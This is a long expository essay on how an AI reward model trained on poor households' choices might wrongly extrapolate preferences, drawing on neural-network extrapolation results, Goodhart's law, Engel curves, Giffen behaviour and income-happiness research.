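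Rocha and colleagues repeated this with 15 networks of 4 to 128 units, and the outputs of 14 grew without limit on both sides. In the exception, every input weight was positive, so the output went flat on the left. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have upper and lower limits, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, though the true value at the edge of the data was 9. Nobody in these experiments fitted a curve like Ada's, but if a GELU network continued her edge slope as closely as it did for x², it would predict about 49 for ten servings.

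### What carries over to a language model

A reward model for an AI assistant is usually a large language model with a final layer that outputs a score. Xu's theorem does not apply to it directly, because the network is neither two layers deep nor infinitely wide, and developers train it on comparisons. It also contains normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network to a standard size.

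*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves, again for infinitely wide networks trained until they stop improving, that a single normalisation layer keeps the average prediction within a fixed limit however far the input is from the data. Without one, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. In small experiments, networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of their data, while normalised ones soon levelled off. When networks were trained on small proteins and tested on larger ones, those with normalisation explained 50 per cent of the variation in a measure of the proteins' structure, compared with 31 per cent for the network without it, although both did about equally well on small proteins.

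A limit on the score does not put a turning point in the right place, and Ziomek and colleagues say that stable predictions need not be correct. If Ada's score rose slowly from 21 at three servings towards a limit of 23, the assistant would still supply ten free servings. But it would be much easier to restrain. If each serving carried a 1-point penalty, the assistant would stop soon after three, whereas with the straight line it would continue to ten.

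Sometimes the prediction goes back down. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often approach a constant, close to the best guess a network could make without seeing any input. For a network trained on Ada's values, that guess is their average, 12 points. The predicted score would therefore fall somewhere beyond three servings, regardless of what the shopper prefers. The assistant might then stop near three, and Ada would lose only 4 points. It would treat Ben the same way, and he would lose 28.

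Rocha and colleagues accept this finding and limit their claim of endless growth to networks without normalisation or output bounds. They consider the constant prediction more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurdly high one.

The largest difference is that a language model reads a menu as text, in which "thirty-two servings" is an ordinary phrase rather than a point far out along an axis. The model has probably read a lot about overeating. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on large amounts of unlabelled data can teach a network useful curves beyond the range of its labelled examples, which may be why pretrained models cope better with unfamiliar inputs. A reward model built on a language model could therefore give thirty-two servings a low score even if its only preference data came from poor families' choices.

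Whether the model predicts a point beyond which people no longer want more meat depends on which parts of its knowledge it learns to use from the comparisons. "More meat" and "closer to a healthy amount of meat" rank menus with one and two servings the same way, so the families' choices favour neither explanation. Text about excess is mostly about health, so a model that relied on it might put the turning point where more meat stops being good for people, even if most customers would choose more.

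### Extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relation tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four kinds. The most relevant here is extremal Goodhart, in which selecting for a high value of a measure leads to conditions where its earlier relation to the goal no longer holds.

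Ada's straight-line model is a clear case. Its score has a correlation of 0.99 with her true value between 0 and 3 servings, but the correlation is zero over the whole range from 0 to 10 and negative from 5 to 10. In regressional Goodhart, by contrast, the measure is the goal plus random noise. The option with the highest score is usually worse than it looks, but in simple cases it still has the highest expected value.

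Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the extremal failure can arise. The model may be too simple, as when an analyst leaves out the higher powers in a formula because they are small in the observed range. Ada's line leaves out the x² term, so it is off by at most 1.5 points within the data but by 71.5 at ten servings. Or the relation itself may change, as the relation between wind speed and height does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Ben's curve changes like this after three servings. A quadratic fits it perfectly up to that point but then wrongly turns down, so an assistant relying on the quadratic would give him five servings, worth 29 points, when he could have had ten, worth 49. The change from hunger to fullness may alter people's values in the same way.

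*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies the damage by what happens to the goal under extreme selection on the measure. In the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum. Ada's case is strong, since her value at ten servings is the lowest between 0 and 10. If her curve levelled off at 25, the case would be weak, because pushing the score higher would eventually stop helping but do no harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) names extremal Goodhart as the likely main reason true quality eventually fell in its experiments.

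*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and points out that weak optimisation may never expose the failure, so small trials may give no warning. Suppose the developers test Ada's assistant by raising the maximum it can supply by one serving at a time. Her value rises from 21 points at three servings to 24 at four and 25 at five, so each step seems to confirm the model. Her value then falls slightly to 24 at six servings, and by eight it is down to 16.

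*Embedded Agency* also describes quantilisation, a way to limit optimisation. The system picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of some ordinary set of options, instead of taking the option with the highest score. If that set is spread evenly over the amounts Ada was already eating, from 0 to 3, the top tenth gives her 20.4 points on average, but if it is spread evenly from 0 to 10, the average is 4.7.

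## Household spending surveys and where demand levels off

The meal planner's developers have no record of anyone eating eight servings of meat a week, but many households eat that much, and statisticians have recorded what families buy since the nineteenth century. A budget survey covers both poor and rich families. If spending on meat rises with income and then levels off, the survey seems to show how much is enough, without extrapolation. This works only if the survey includes enough rich households, and if a poor family that grows richer will come to spend like today's rich families.

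### A formula with a peak built in

In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel compared the budgets of Belgian working families. *Back to Engel* (Chai and Moneta, 2012) reports that families on relief spent 70.9 per cent of their money on food, poor but independent families 67.4 per cent, and comfortable families 62.4 per cent. Engel concluded that the poorer a family is, the larger the share of its budget it spends on food, a generalisation now known as Engel's law.

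Food spending can rise even as its share of the budget falls. By the economist George Stigler's later figures, the three groups spent 649, 845 and 1,214 francs in total, so their food cost about 460, 569 and 758 francs. The comfortable families still spent the most on food, so Engel's law alone is not evidence that anyone had enough.

An Engel curve relates a household's income or total spending to its spending on one good. A common formula for it is the Working-Leser form, which makes the good's share of the budget, w, a straight line in the logarithm of total spending, x:

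$$w = \alpha + \beta \ln x$$

Here x is a multiple of some base level, so α is the share at the base. Spending on the good is x times w, and the slope of that curve is w + β. If β is negative, as Engel's law implies for food, spending on the good stops rising when its share has fallen to −β, and then declines.

Suppose α is 0.6 and β is −0.12. Food's share of spending falls to 0.12 when ln x is 4, so food spending peaks when total spending is about 55 times the base. The share reaches zero when ln x is 5, or about 148 times the base, and beyond that the formula gives negative food spending. The table compares this with a curve that has the same height and slope at the base, but on which food spending always rises by 0.8 per cent when total spending rises by 1 per cent.

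| Total spending (multiple of base) | Food spending, Working-Leser | Food spending, constant 0.8 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 55 | 6.6 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 23.9 |
| 200 | −7.2 | 41.6 |

It would be hard to tell these curves apart with a survey of families between one and three times the base. In Engel's own figures, a Working-Leser line through his poorest and most comfortable groups has a β of about −0.135 and misses the middle group's food share by only a twentieth of a percentage point. The same line implies that food spending peaks when total spending reaches about 45,000 francs, which is 37 times what the comfortable families spent and far beyond any family in the data.

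The peak follows from the algebra. The shares of all goods must add up to one at every level of spending, so their βs add up to zero. Unless every share is constant, at least one good has a negative β, and the formula predicts that spending on it eventually falls. An assistant that relied on this formula would find a turning point for some good in any population whose budget shares vary with income.

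The curve with no peak probably errs the other way, by predicting too much food spending for rich families. *Unpacking Household Engel Curves* (2020), a working paper on spending within households, reports that Hendrik Houthakker's 1957 estimates for 30 countries largely confirmed Engel's law, and that food spending tended to respond more strongly to income in the poorer countries. If this effect weakens as people get richer, a constant response of 0.8 per cent taken from poor families is too high for rich ones.

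Banks, Blundell and Lewbel (1997), in *Quadratic Engel Curves And Consumer Demand*, examined a long series of expenditure surveys without assuming a formula in advance. They concluded that the shares need a further term, λ(ln x)², which lets a share fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. In the example above, a λ of 0.01 removes the peak, so food spending rises forever, while a λ of −0.005 lowers the peak from 55 times the base to about 27. Yet at three times the base, the first term raises the share by only 1.2 percentage points and the second lowers it by only 0.6. The quadratic form fits the data better, but its predictions outside the range of the data depend on a small coefficient that poor families' budgets can barely determine.

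Recent work gives qualified support for the extra curvature. *Distributional Effects in Censored Quantile Regressions with Endogeneity and Heteroskedasticity* (2026) reports that the budget shares of fares and fuel first fall and then rise as total spending grows, so a line fitted to poorer households would slope the wrong way for richer ones. *Testing Heteroskedasticity Under Measurement Error* (2026) applied the Working-Leser form to American spending in 2023 and found that households' scatter around the line varied with their total spending. The paper takes this as support for higher-order terms, but the evidence is indirect because scatter can also vary around a straight line.

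Even within the range of the data, estimates of how a category's budget share changes with total spending can depend on the method. *SLIM* (2025) re-estimated Arthur Lewbel and Krishna Pendakur's 2009 model of Canadian household spending with a different method and found that the budget share of household operation falls once total spending is high. In the original estimate, it kept rising almost linearly over the same range.

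### How often British spending levelled off

Chai and Moneta (2014), in *Escaping Satiation Dynamics*, estimated how household spending on a good changes with total spending, without choosing a formula for the curve. They used the UK Family Expenditure Survey for 1974, 1986 and 2001 and examined 18 categories, from beef and sugar to furniture and telephone services, with spending adjusted for price changes. To estimate the curve's slope at £500 of total spending, for example, their method fits a straight line that gives more weight to households whose total spending is closer to £500. The line's slope estimates how much of an extra pound a household at that level would spend on the good. Repeating this at each level of total spending gives the slope along the whole curve. Statisticians call this a kernel estimate, after the function that sets the weights.

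Satiation was classed as weak if the estimated slope reached zero at any level of total spending, and strong if the limits of its confidence interval also reached zero. In 1974, 13 categories showed weak satiation and five showed strong satiation: footwear, furniture, audiovisual equipment, domestic services and telephone services. In 2001, 11 showed weak satiation, three showed strong satiation and four showed none. Food, the textbook example of a good people can have enough of, showed only weak satiation in both years.

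The counts probably overstate how often demand levelled off. A noisy estimate of a slope can reach zero somewhere even if the true slope is always positive. A zero slope at one level also does not show that spending stays flat above it, and formal tests for a turning point require more than a zero slope at one level.

The estimates are noisiest among rich households because there are few of them. Each survey covered about 7,000 households, but Chai and Moneta kept only those with two or three members and a head aged 21 to 60, to compare similar families. They also dropped households that bought nothing in a category, and any whose total spending, or spending on the category, was more than three standard deviations from the mean. The remaining samples ranged from 269 households for soft drinks in 1974 to 2,170 for food in 1986.

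These are ordinary precautions, but they discard some of the most useful evidence about abundance. They remove the biggest spenders as outliers. They also exclude rich households that have stopped buying a good such as lamb, which would otherwise lower the curve for that good.

### Why the levels move

Spending plateaus shifted as Britain grew richer, which suggests they are not fixed features of human wants. Between 1974 and 2001, the level at which spending stopped rising went up in 10 of the 18 categories. It nearly quadrupled for clothing, after adjusting for prices, but fell to about a fifth of its 1974 level for fresh milk.

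Chai and Moneta also tested whether whole curves had shifted, separately for households with above-average and below-average incomes. All 18 curves had shifted among the richer households, but among the poorer ones the test found no significant shift in seven categories, including food. The test is sensitive to sample size, so the exact count matters less than the pattern. The curves were steadier over the incomes that poor families' choices cover than over the higher incomes to which a model would have to extrapolate.

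One possible reason is that businesses respond to satiation. The economist Ulrich Witt suggested that when demand for a product slows, its makers have an incentive to improve it or find new uses for it, so that people start spending more again. Chai and Moneta call this the satiation-escape hypothesis. They cite the sweetener industry, which introduced artificial sweeteners when demand for sugar slowed, so that spending could keep rising. British spending on telephone services showed strong satiation in 1974, but households could not yet buy mobile phones or answering machines.

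The evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive at best. Of the five categories with strong satiation in 1974, three later changed in the level, position and shape of their curves, and the other two changed in two of these ways. But the categories with weak satiation were about as unstable, and every category had shown some satiation in 1974, so there was no unsatiated group for comparison. Chai and Moneta could not separate the effect of new products from changes in relative prices or in inequality, and they call their evidence tentative. A simple price explanation does not fit the data either, because the limit for audiovisual equipment rose even though the equipment became much cheaper relative to other goods, which should have let more households reach the old limit.

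Whatever the cause, the movement bears out the economist Trygve Haavelmo's 1947 warning that Engel curves cannot be assumed to stay the same when the distribution of income changes. A single family that grows richer can move along the existing curve because the shops, prices and its neighbours' habits stay as they were. If millions of families grow richer, firms design new products for them and prices change, so the curve shifts. The meal planner might therefore use a survey of today's rich to predict one newly rich customer's choices well and still be wrong about a whole population leaving poverty.

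*The Transformation of Hunger* uses an 1888 survey to study American and British industrial workers, who by conventional measures were two to four times as wealthy as poor people in developing countries today. Yet the workers' calorie intake responded more strongly to income than estimates show for households in those countries now. Extrapolating from today's poor to people with a few times their income would therefore underestimate how hungry the workers were.

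Engel curves also differ between places at the same time. *Linear Regression* (2026) fitted five forms of the food Engel curve to 239,744 Indian households surveyed in 2022–23, and for each form rejected the hypothesis that the states share parameters. With so many households, even modest differences would be statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that the differences are large.

*The Empirical Welfare Content of International Price and Income Comparisons* (2025) finds that the total purchases of 103 countries in 2017 are consistent with a single homothetic consumer, meaning one who would buy twice as much of everything if income doubled and prices stayed the same. Such a consumer violates Engel's law and never has enough of anything. This result is compatible with the findings from household surveys because each country contributes only one set of purchases, made at its own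 prices, so price differences can account for patterns that researchers using a household survey would attribute to income. As with the shopping records that Afriat's theorem covers, a good fit to a consumer who always wants more is weak evidence that real people always want more.

### Quantity, quality and benefit

Engel curves usually measure spending, but the meal planner has to choose a number of servings. A household that switches from five servings of meat at £1 each to five better ones at £3 each has tripled its spending without eating any more. If the planner relied on spending, it would infer that the household wants more meat and might recommend fifteen servings. Adjusting for a general rise in meat prices would not correct this, because the household has chosen a more expensive kind of meat.

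This switch to quality seems to be common. Chai and Moneta cite a study of Russian households in which growth in the quantity of food slowed as demand rose for new varieties and better quality. *Food, Affluence and the Consumption Basket* (2026) measures the quality of what people eat by distinguishing luxuries from necessities. Total spending on food can therefore keep rising after people have all the food they want, and this is not evidence that they would benefit from larger portions.

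Flat spending, like Ada's receipts, doesn't show whether the next serving would do some good, no good or harm. Chai and Moneta recount the economist Luigi Pasinetti's argument that the marginal utility of a good can fall sharply once it has met a physiological need, and can even become negative. The way a household divides its budget also doesn't show how much an extra pound is worth to it, which economists estimate separately as the elasticity of marginal utility.

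People's beliefs about a good also affect where spending on it levels off. In the mid-1970s, health campaigns in Europe publicised the link between sugar and obesity, and consumers changed their diets. Sugar's effects on the body had not changed, so at least one of the two spending patterns was a poor guide to what was good for people.

Household totals also don't show who gets the food. *Unpacking Household Engel Curves* points out that other members of a household influence what each person consumes, and that ordinary household surveys cannot identify this effect. A family's meat spending could level off while the parents eat more than is good for them and a child still gets too little.

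### Inferring when hunger ends

The share of calories that people get from a staple food provides evidence of satiation that total spending does not. A staple such as rice is usually the cheapest source of calories, so people who are short of calories eat mostly rice. Once they have enough, they give more weight to taste and replace some of the rice with foods that cost more per calorie, so the staple's share falls.

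Jensen and Miller (2008), in *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption*, sorted poor Chinese households by the share of their calories that came from the staple food. An income or calorie threshold would misclassify people, because a large labourer needs far more food than a small clerk. The staple's share of the cheapest adequate diet varies much less. Jensen and Miller calculated this diet, using rice and bean curd, for people of different weights, ages and activity levels in Hunan province, and rice always supplied between 79 and 86 per cent of the calories. A household that gets a smaller share from rice is probably spending some of its money on taste.

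The two economists were looking for Giffen behaviour, in which people buy more of a good when its price rises and less when it falls. Suppose a person needs ten portions of food a week and has 14 to spend. A portion of rice costs 1.25 and a portion of meat costs 5. The most meat this person can buy without going hungry is 0.4 portions, with 9.6 portions of rice. If a subsidy cuts the price of rice to 1, the person can afford one portion of meat and nine of rice, and so eats less rice. Somebody with only 10 to spend buys no meat at either price, so the subsidy raises the amount of rice they buy from eight portions to ten.

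Jensen and Miller tested this in 2006 with 1,300 poor urban households, half in Hunan, where the staple is rice, and half in Gansu, where it is wheat. For five months, they gave randomly chosen households vouchers that took 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30 yuan off the price of 500 grams of the staple. Rice in Hunan cost about 1.2 yuan for that amount, so the discount there was 8 to 25 per cent. Each household member reported everything they had eaten the previous day, once before the subsidy, once during it and once after it ended.

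In Hunan, households that had been getting less than 80 per cent of their calories from rice ate 0.45 per cent less rice for each 1 per cent fall in its price. Households above 80 per cent ate more, as the example predicts for the very poorest. The reduction was largest among households that had been getting about 70 per cent of their calories from rice. Below about 53 per cent, among the least poor, households again ate more rice as its price fell, although the estimates for narrow bands are imprecise. Among households that had been eating at least 50 grams of meat per person a day, meat consumption rose by about 1.1 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in the price of rice.

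The evidence from Gansu is weaker. Jensen and Miller found no Giffen behaviour in the full sample there. It appeared among households with staple shares between 40 and 60 per cent, but was significant only at the 10 per cent level. It also appeared in the small group that had been eating at least 50 grams of meat per person a day, who ate about 1.3 per cent less wheat for each 1 per cent fall in its price. Jensen and Miller acknowledge that searching many ranges for a result risks bias. Two features of Gansu may explain the weaker evidence. Few households ate meat, so most had little to cut back, and they could also buy wheat as noodles or bread, which the vouchers did not cover.

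In Hunan, many households ate less rice when they received the subsidy because they could now afford food they liked better. A fall in the quantity people eat is therefore not reliable evidence that they previously had more than they wanted. An Engel curve for rice that turns down as income rises can have the same explanation, so the downturn is not evidence that rice harms people.

In 2011, Jensen and Miller proposed the staple share as a measure of undernutrition. Kaicker and Gaiha examined the proposal with Indian household data in *Calorie Thresholds and Undernutrition in India, 1993–2004* (2011). They list among its merits that it needs no official calorie norm and that its threshold comes from people's behaviour. The meal planner's developers could ask each family what it ate the day before and use the staple share to distinguish families whose menu choices are driven by hunger from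 those whose choices are not, even when their incomes are the same.

Sorting families by the share of their calories that comes from rice would misclassify some of them. A family that simply loves rice would look hungry, and one with expensive tastes might look well fed while going short of food. Sorting also wouldn't make up for the lack of data on higher meat consumption. A family that gets half its calories from rice is probably past the point where hunger determines what it eats, but people in Hunan ate only 42 grams of meat a day on average, too little for their diaries to show when more meat becomes too much.

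## Estimates of how fast the value of money falls

Governments need to know how much an extra pound is worth at different incomes so they can compare gains to poor people with gains to rich people. An AI system that learned preferences from poor people would need the same information to estimate when more money stops being worth the effort of getting it.

### A curve with one parameter

Most estimates assume the constant-elasticity utility function. For an income of y, it is

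$$u(y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{y^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} & \eta \neq 1 \\ \ln y & \eta = 1 \end{cases}$$

The slope of this curve is the marginal utility of income, y^(−η). The exponent η is the elasticity of marginal utility, so when income rises by 1 per cent, the value of an extra pound falls by about η per cent. If η is 0, an extra pound is worth the same to everyone. If η is 1, it is worth ten times as much to someone with £10,000 a year as to someone with £100,000, and if η is 2, it is worth a hundred times as much.

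The formula uses the same η at every income, so economists can estimate η from people in the middle of the income range and apply it to people far above them. The extrapolation then depends entirely on the assumption that η is constant.

### Inferring η from choices and taxes

Most estimates come from how people's saving responds to interest rates. People who value an extra pound much less in good years than in bad ones will want to keep their spending steady, so a higher interest rate will do little to make them postpone spending. If a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate raises the yearly growth of their spending by b percentage points, η is 1/b. If b is two-thirds, η is 1.5. The method assumes that people can borrow freely, and that what they spend this year doesn't affect how much they enjoy spending next year. Poor families often can't borrow, so their spending may follow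 their pay whatever they would prefer.

Insurance purchases can be used to estimate η because insurers charge more than they expect to pay out. If premiums exceed claims by a proportion λ, someone with a constant η should leave a share λ/η of their wealth uninsured. If premiums are 30 per cent above claims and people leave a fifth of their wealth uninsured, η is again 1.5. This assumes that people know how likely they are to make a claim.

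The responses of food demand to income and to price together give an estimate. Suppose food takes a fifth of the budget, and demand for it rises by 0.5 per cent when income rises by 1 per cent and falls by 0.3 per cent when its price rises by 1 per cent (leaving aside the effect of the price on real income). The estimate is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.3, which is also 1.5. This method is valid only if people's enjoyment of food doesn't depend on what else they have.

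Tax schedules require a different kind of assumption, that legislators set rates so that everyone sacrifices the same amount of utility. If a is the share of income a person pays in tax and m is the rate on the last pound, equal sacrifice implies

$$\eta = \frac{\ln(1-m)}{\ln(1-a)}$$

An average tax rate of 20 per cent with a marginal rate of 30 per cent gives an estimate of 1.6. But legislators also consider work incentives and interest groups. Even if they aimed at equal sacrifice, the estimate would reflect their judgement of what money is worth to other people.

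*New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2018) applied all four methods to British data, including tax schedules going back to 1948. Groom and Maddison combined the results with an existing estimate from well-being surveys and arrived at an elasticity of 1.5. The five estimates did not differ significantly, and the confidence interval excluded 1, the value behind the British government's guidance at the time. Earlier proposals had varied more. Groom and Maddison cite best guesses from 0.83 to about 2, and a survey of over 200 discounting experts with a mean answer of 1.3 and a median of 1.

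### Asking people how happy they are

People's choices depend on what they expect money to do for them, and those expectations can be wrong. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, therefore estimated η from how happy or satisfied people said they were. They used six surveys that together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10. After allowing for age, sex, education, work and marriage, they found the value of η that made the utility formula best predict the answers. The six estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined value of 1.26 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. Estimates were also close to 1.26 for men and women, younger and older people, and people with more and less education.

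The agreement is impressive, but the sample leaves out people who matter for extrapolation. Layard and colleagues dropped the 5 per cent at each extreme whose incomes were furthest above or below what their circumstances predicted, because they judged many of these incomes to be errors or temporary. Among the people they dropped, happiness had no clear relation to income. Their method also gives each country its own baseline, because Danes may describe the same feelings more positively than Poles do. The estimate therefore comes from comparing richer and poorer people within a country rather than poor countries with rich ones.

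A later meta-analysis pooled 1,711 estimates from 158 British and American studies, most of them based on saving. The mean was 1.61, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.05, but individual estimates were much more scattered. Of those based on saving, 14 per cent were negative, which would mean that a pound is worth more to the rich, and 26 per cent were above 5. Studies published since 2000 averaged 1.1, although differences by date, country and method were not significant once the analysis controlled for all three together. The meta-analysis left out other countries because estimates vary considerably between them, so even a precise mean for Britain and America might not apply to a population that is short of food.

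### A hundredfold rise in income

Which of these values is right makes little difference over a small range of incomes. The table measures gains in units of the starting income, valued at what a pound was worth at the start. Doubling a household's income would therefore be worth 1 if each extra pound were worth as much as the last.

| η | Value of doubling income | Value of a hundredfold rise | Fall in marginal utility after a hundredfold rise | Share of all possible gain |
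|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 4.6 | 100-fold | no limit to the gain |
| 1.18 | 0.65 | 3.1 | 230-fold | 56% |
| 1.26 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 330-fold | 70% |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.8 | 1,000-fold | 90% |
| 1.61 | 0.57 | 1.5 | 1,660-fold | 94% |
| 2.05 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 12,600-fold | 99% |

The value of doubling income differs by about a tenth between η = 1.26 and η = 1.61. After a hundredfold rise in income, an extra pound is worth five times as much if η is 1.26 as it is if η is 1.61. When η is above 1, total utility approaches a ceiling, and a k-fold rise in income captures 1 − k^(1−η) of the possible gain. Capturing nine-tenths of that gain would take a 44-fold rise if η is 1.61, but a rise of about 7,000-fold if η is 1.26.

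If η is 1 or less, the possible gain from getting richer has no limit. At exactly 1, each further hundredfold rise is worth as much as the one before. The median expert's answer therefore implies an unlimited gain, while the mean answer of 1.3 implies that the gain is limited and that a hundredfold rise would achieve three-quarters of it.

Even people who estimate η are reluctant to rely on it over this range. If η is 1.61, a dollar to an American household on $5,000 a year should count 82 times as much as one to a household with the median income, and a dollar to a household on $500,000 should count a twentieth as much. The economists who did the meta-analysis limit these weights to between 0.5 and 5 in applied work.

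Some evidence also suggests that η is not constant. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* reports that the contribution of log income to people's ratings of their lives peaks at about $665 a year, close to the global poverty line, then shrinks but stays positive. With a constant η, the benefit of a 10 per cent rise in income could not first grow with income and then shrink. If the reported pattern is right, a curve fitted only to people below the peak would have an η below 1 and would predict unlimited gains for the rich.

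The curve rises at every income, whatever the value of η, because its slope, y^(−η), is always positive. Even if large fortunes made people miserable, and a survey included enough rich people to show it, fitting this formula would produce a higher η and a flatter curve that still rose. An assistant relying on it would always accept free money on a household's behalf, however rich the household already was. Detecting harm from excess requires a more flexible model, and researchers have used several in a long dispute about whether well-being levels off with income.

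### Whether well-being levels off

The best-known claim that emotional well-being plateaus as income rises came in 2010 from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton. They used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that asked Americans yes-or-no questions about the day before, such as whether they had felt happiness or worry during a lot of it. Average emotional well-being rose with household income up to a point, but households on $90,000 to $120,000 were statistically indistinguishable from those on more. People's ratings of their lives as a whole kept rising with income. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) note in *Income and emotional well-being* that the $75,000 figure newspapers repeated was only the midpoint of the $60,000 to $90,000 income band.

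Jebb, Tay and colleagues (2018), in *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, fitted smooth curves called splines to Gallup poll data from 1.7 million people worldwide to look for incomes above which well-being stops rising. Emotional well-being stopped rising at $60,000 to $75,000 and life ratings at $95,000. These incomes are household totals divided by the square root of the number of people in the household, so $95,000 corresponds to $190,000 for a household of four. The threshold for life ratings ranged from $35,000 in Latin America to $125,000 in Australia and New Zealand.

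This study also comes closest to finding an income above which life ratings fall. Worldwide, the average life rating was 7.58 at the threshold and 7.40 above it. The fall was significant in five of nine regions, and largest in East Asia, from 7.04 to 6.61. However, only about 1 per cent of the people in the analysis had incomes above the global threshold, and Jebb and colleagues acknowledge that some people may report falsely high incomes. They compared their data with official statistics in three places and found no sign that this had distorted the thresholds. But the thresholds also depended on how flexible the curve was. For negative feelings in western Europe, cutting the number of knots from six to four lowered the estimate from $95,000 to $50,000.

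In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. The app collected about 1.7 million reports. Average well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income. The slope was 0.109 standard deviations per unit of log income up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it, so doubling income was associated with a rise of about 0.08 standard deviations at any income level. This linear relationship corresponds to η = 1, under which well-being has no upper limit as income grows.

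Killingsworth suspected that the survey questions had produced the earlier plateau. In the studies that had found one, more than 70 per cent of the poorest people already gave the most positive answer, as did well over 80 per cent of the rich, so there was little room to record any improvement. On the continuous scale, only 5.5 per cent of reports were at the maximum. A reward model fitted to thumbs-up ratings could learn a false plateau in the same way if most users pressed thumbs-up.

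Kahneman and Killingsworth re-examined the smartphone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They compared people at the same rank of happiness within each income band, rather than comparing averages. Among the unhappiest 15 per cent, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and hardly at all beyond it. In the middle of the distribution it rose steadily, and among the happiest 30 per cent it rose faster above $100,000 than below. Killingsworth and colleagues concluded that the yes-or-no questions had measured unhappiness, because they could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. On this account, money relieves some kinds of misery up to a point, and the misery that remains may be grief or depression that money can't relieve.

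Later analysis has weakened that settlement. The joint paper took its threshold from the 2010 study, adjusted for inflation, rather than estimating it from the new data. *Income and emotional well-being* (Bennedsen, 2024) used the same kind of model but estimated the threshold from the data. The best-fitting threshold was between $175,000 and $250,000, and above it well-being was flat for both happy and unhappy people. Only three income bands lie above that threshold, and they contain about 9 per cent of the sample.

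Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects to the model, which fits separate lines below and above the threshold without requiring them to meet. The fitted lines imply that the unhappiest people suddenly become happier at $100,000. When Arslan joined the lines, no slope changed significantly. A flexible curve did not clearly predict the data better than a straight line at any rank of happiness. If the curve flattened at all, it did so above $200,000, where there are few people.

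Analyses of the same 33,391 people have therefore supported a plateau at $100,000 among the unhappy, a plateau near $200,000 for everyone, and no plateau. In all of them, average well-being rises up to roughly $200,000, and the results differ mostly for incomes at the edge of the data. In *Money and Happiness (2024)*, Killingsworth compared a similar American sample with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129, and found that happiness continued to rise. Such data are scarce, and Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues could find only one earlier sample of millionaires, 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans.

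All of these differences are small. In the smartphone data, median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. The estimates also compare different people, so they may partly reflect happier people earning more. Lotteries and cash transfers are a better test of how money affects happiness.

### How much money people say they want

People could stop wanting more income even though more would still make them feel better, or the reverse. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they wanted in their absolutely ideal life. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough to make them the richest person in the world. Fewer than a quarter chose the top amount, and most chose $10 million or less, according to *Is modern economics built on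 a lie?*, an account of the survey published by CUSP, a British research centre on sustainable prosperity.

These answers are evidence against the assumption that everyone always wants more, which shopping records can't test. But participants were asked what an ideal life requires and never had to turn money down, so someone who said $10 million might still accept $20 million. Most were also describing a life far richer than any they had known, so their answers may depend as much on what they could imagine as on how much they would want.

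Some economists have argued that people's wants grow with their incomes, citing work by Richard Easterlin and others on American survey data from 1975 to 1991. If wants do grow with income, a limit people state while poor will be too low once they are rich. Bain and Bongiorno argue in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* that the cited work relied on highly selective subsets of the data, and they analyse the full set of 11,865 people.

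### Whether a seven means the same to rich and poor

Estimates of η from happiness surveys treat each step on the scale as an equal amount of happiness. If people near the top squeeze larger differences in feeling into each step, their answers will level off even if their feelings don't. Suppose that true utility is logarithmic, with an η of 1 and no ceiling, and that people report it as

$$h = \frac{1 - e^{-0.26\,u}}{0.26}$$

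Substituting ln y for u gives exactly the curve with an η of 1.26. No one could tell from the answers alone whether a person's gains from money have a limit, or are unlimited but compressed in the person's answers.

The compression would have to be severe, though. In the surveys that Layard and colleagues used, a tenfold difference in income went with a difference of roughly one to two points on the ten-point scale. For a true η of 1 to appear as 1.26, answers would have to become 45 per cent less responsive to true happiness within those one or two points. Layard and colleagues found signs of compression in Germany, where the answers of people followed for years varied less near the top of the scale, but correcting for it lowered their estimate only to 1.24. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, ran experiments on how people use such scales and found that the steps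 between points were only mildly unequal.

Mild departures can still matter for weighing one benefit against another. Kaiser and Lepinteur re-ran more than 40,000 published estimates from over 80 papers. The directions of the effects of income and unemployment were fairly robust, but the amount of income that would make up for losing a job varied substantially under plausible readings of the scale. An assistant could learn from such surveys that money and work both matter to people and still badly misjudge how much of one makes up for losing the other.

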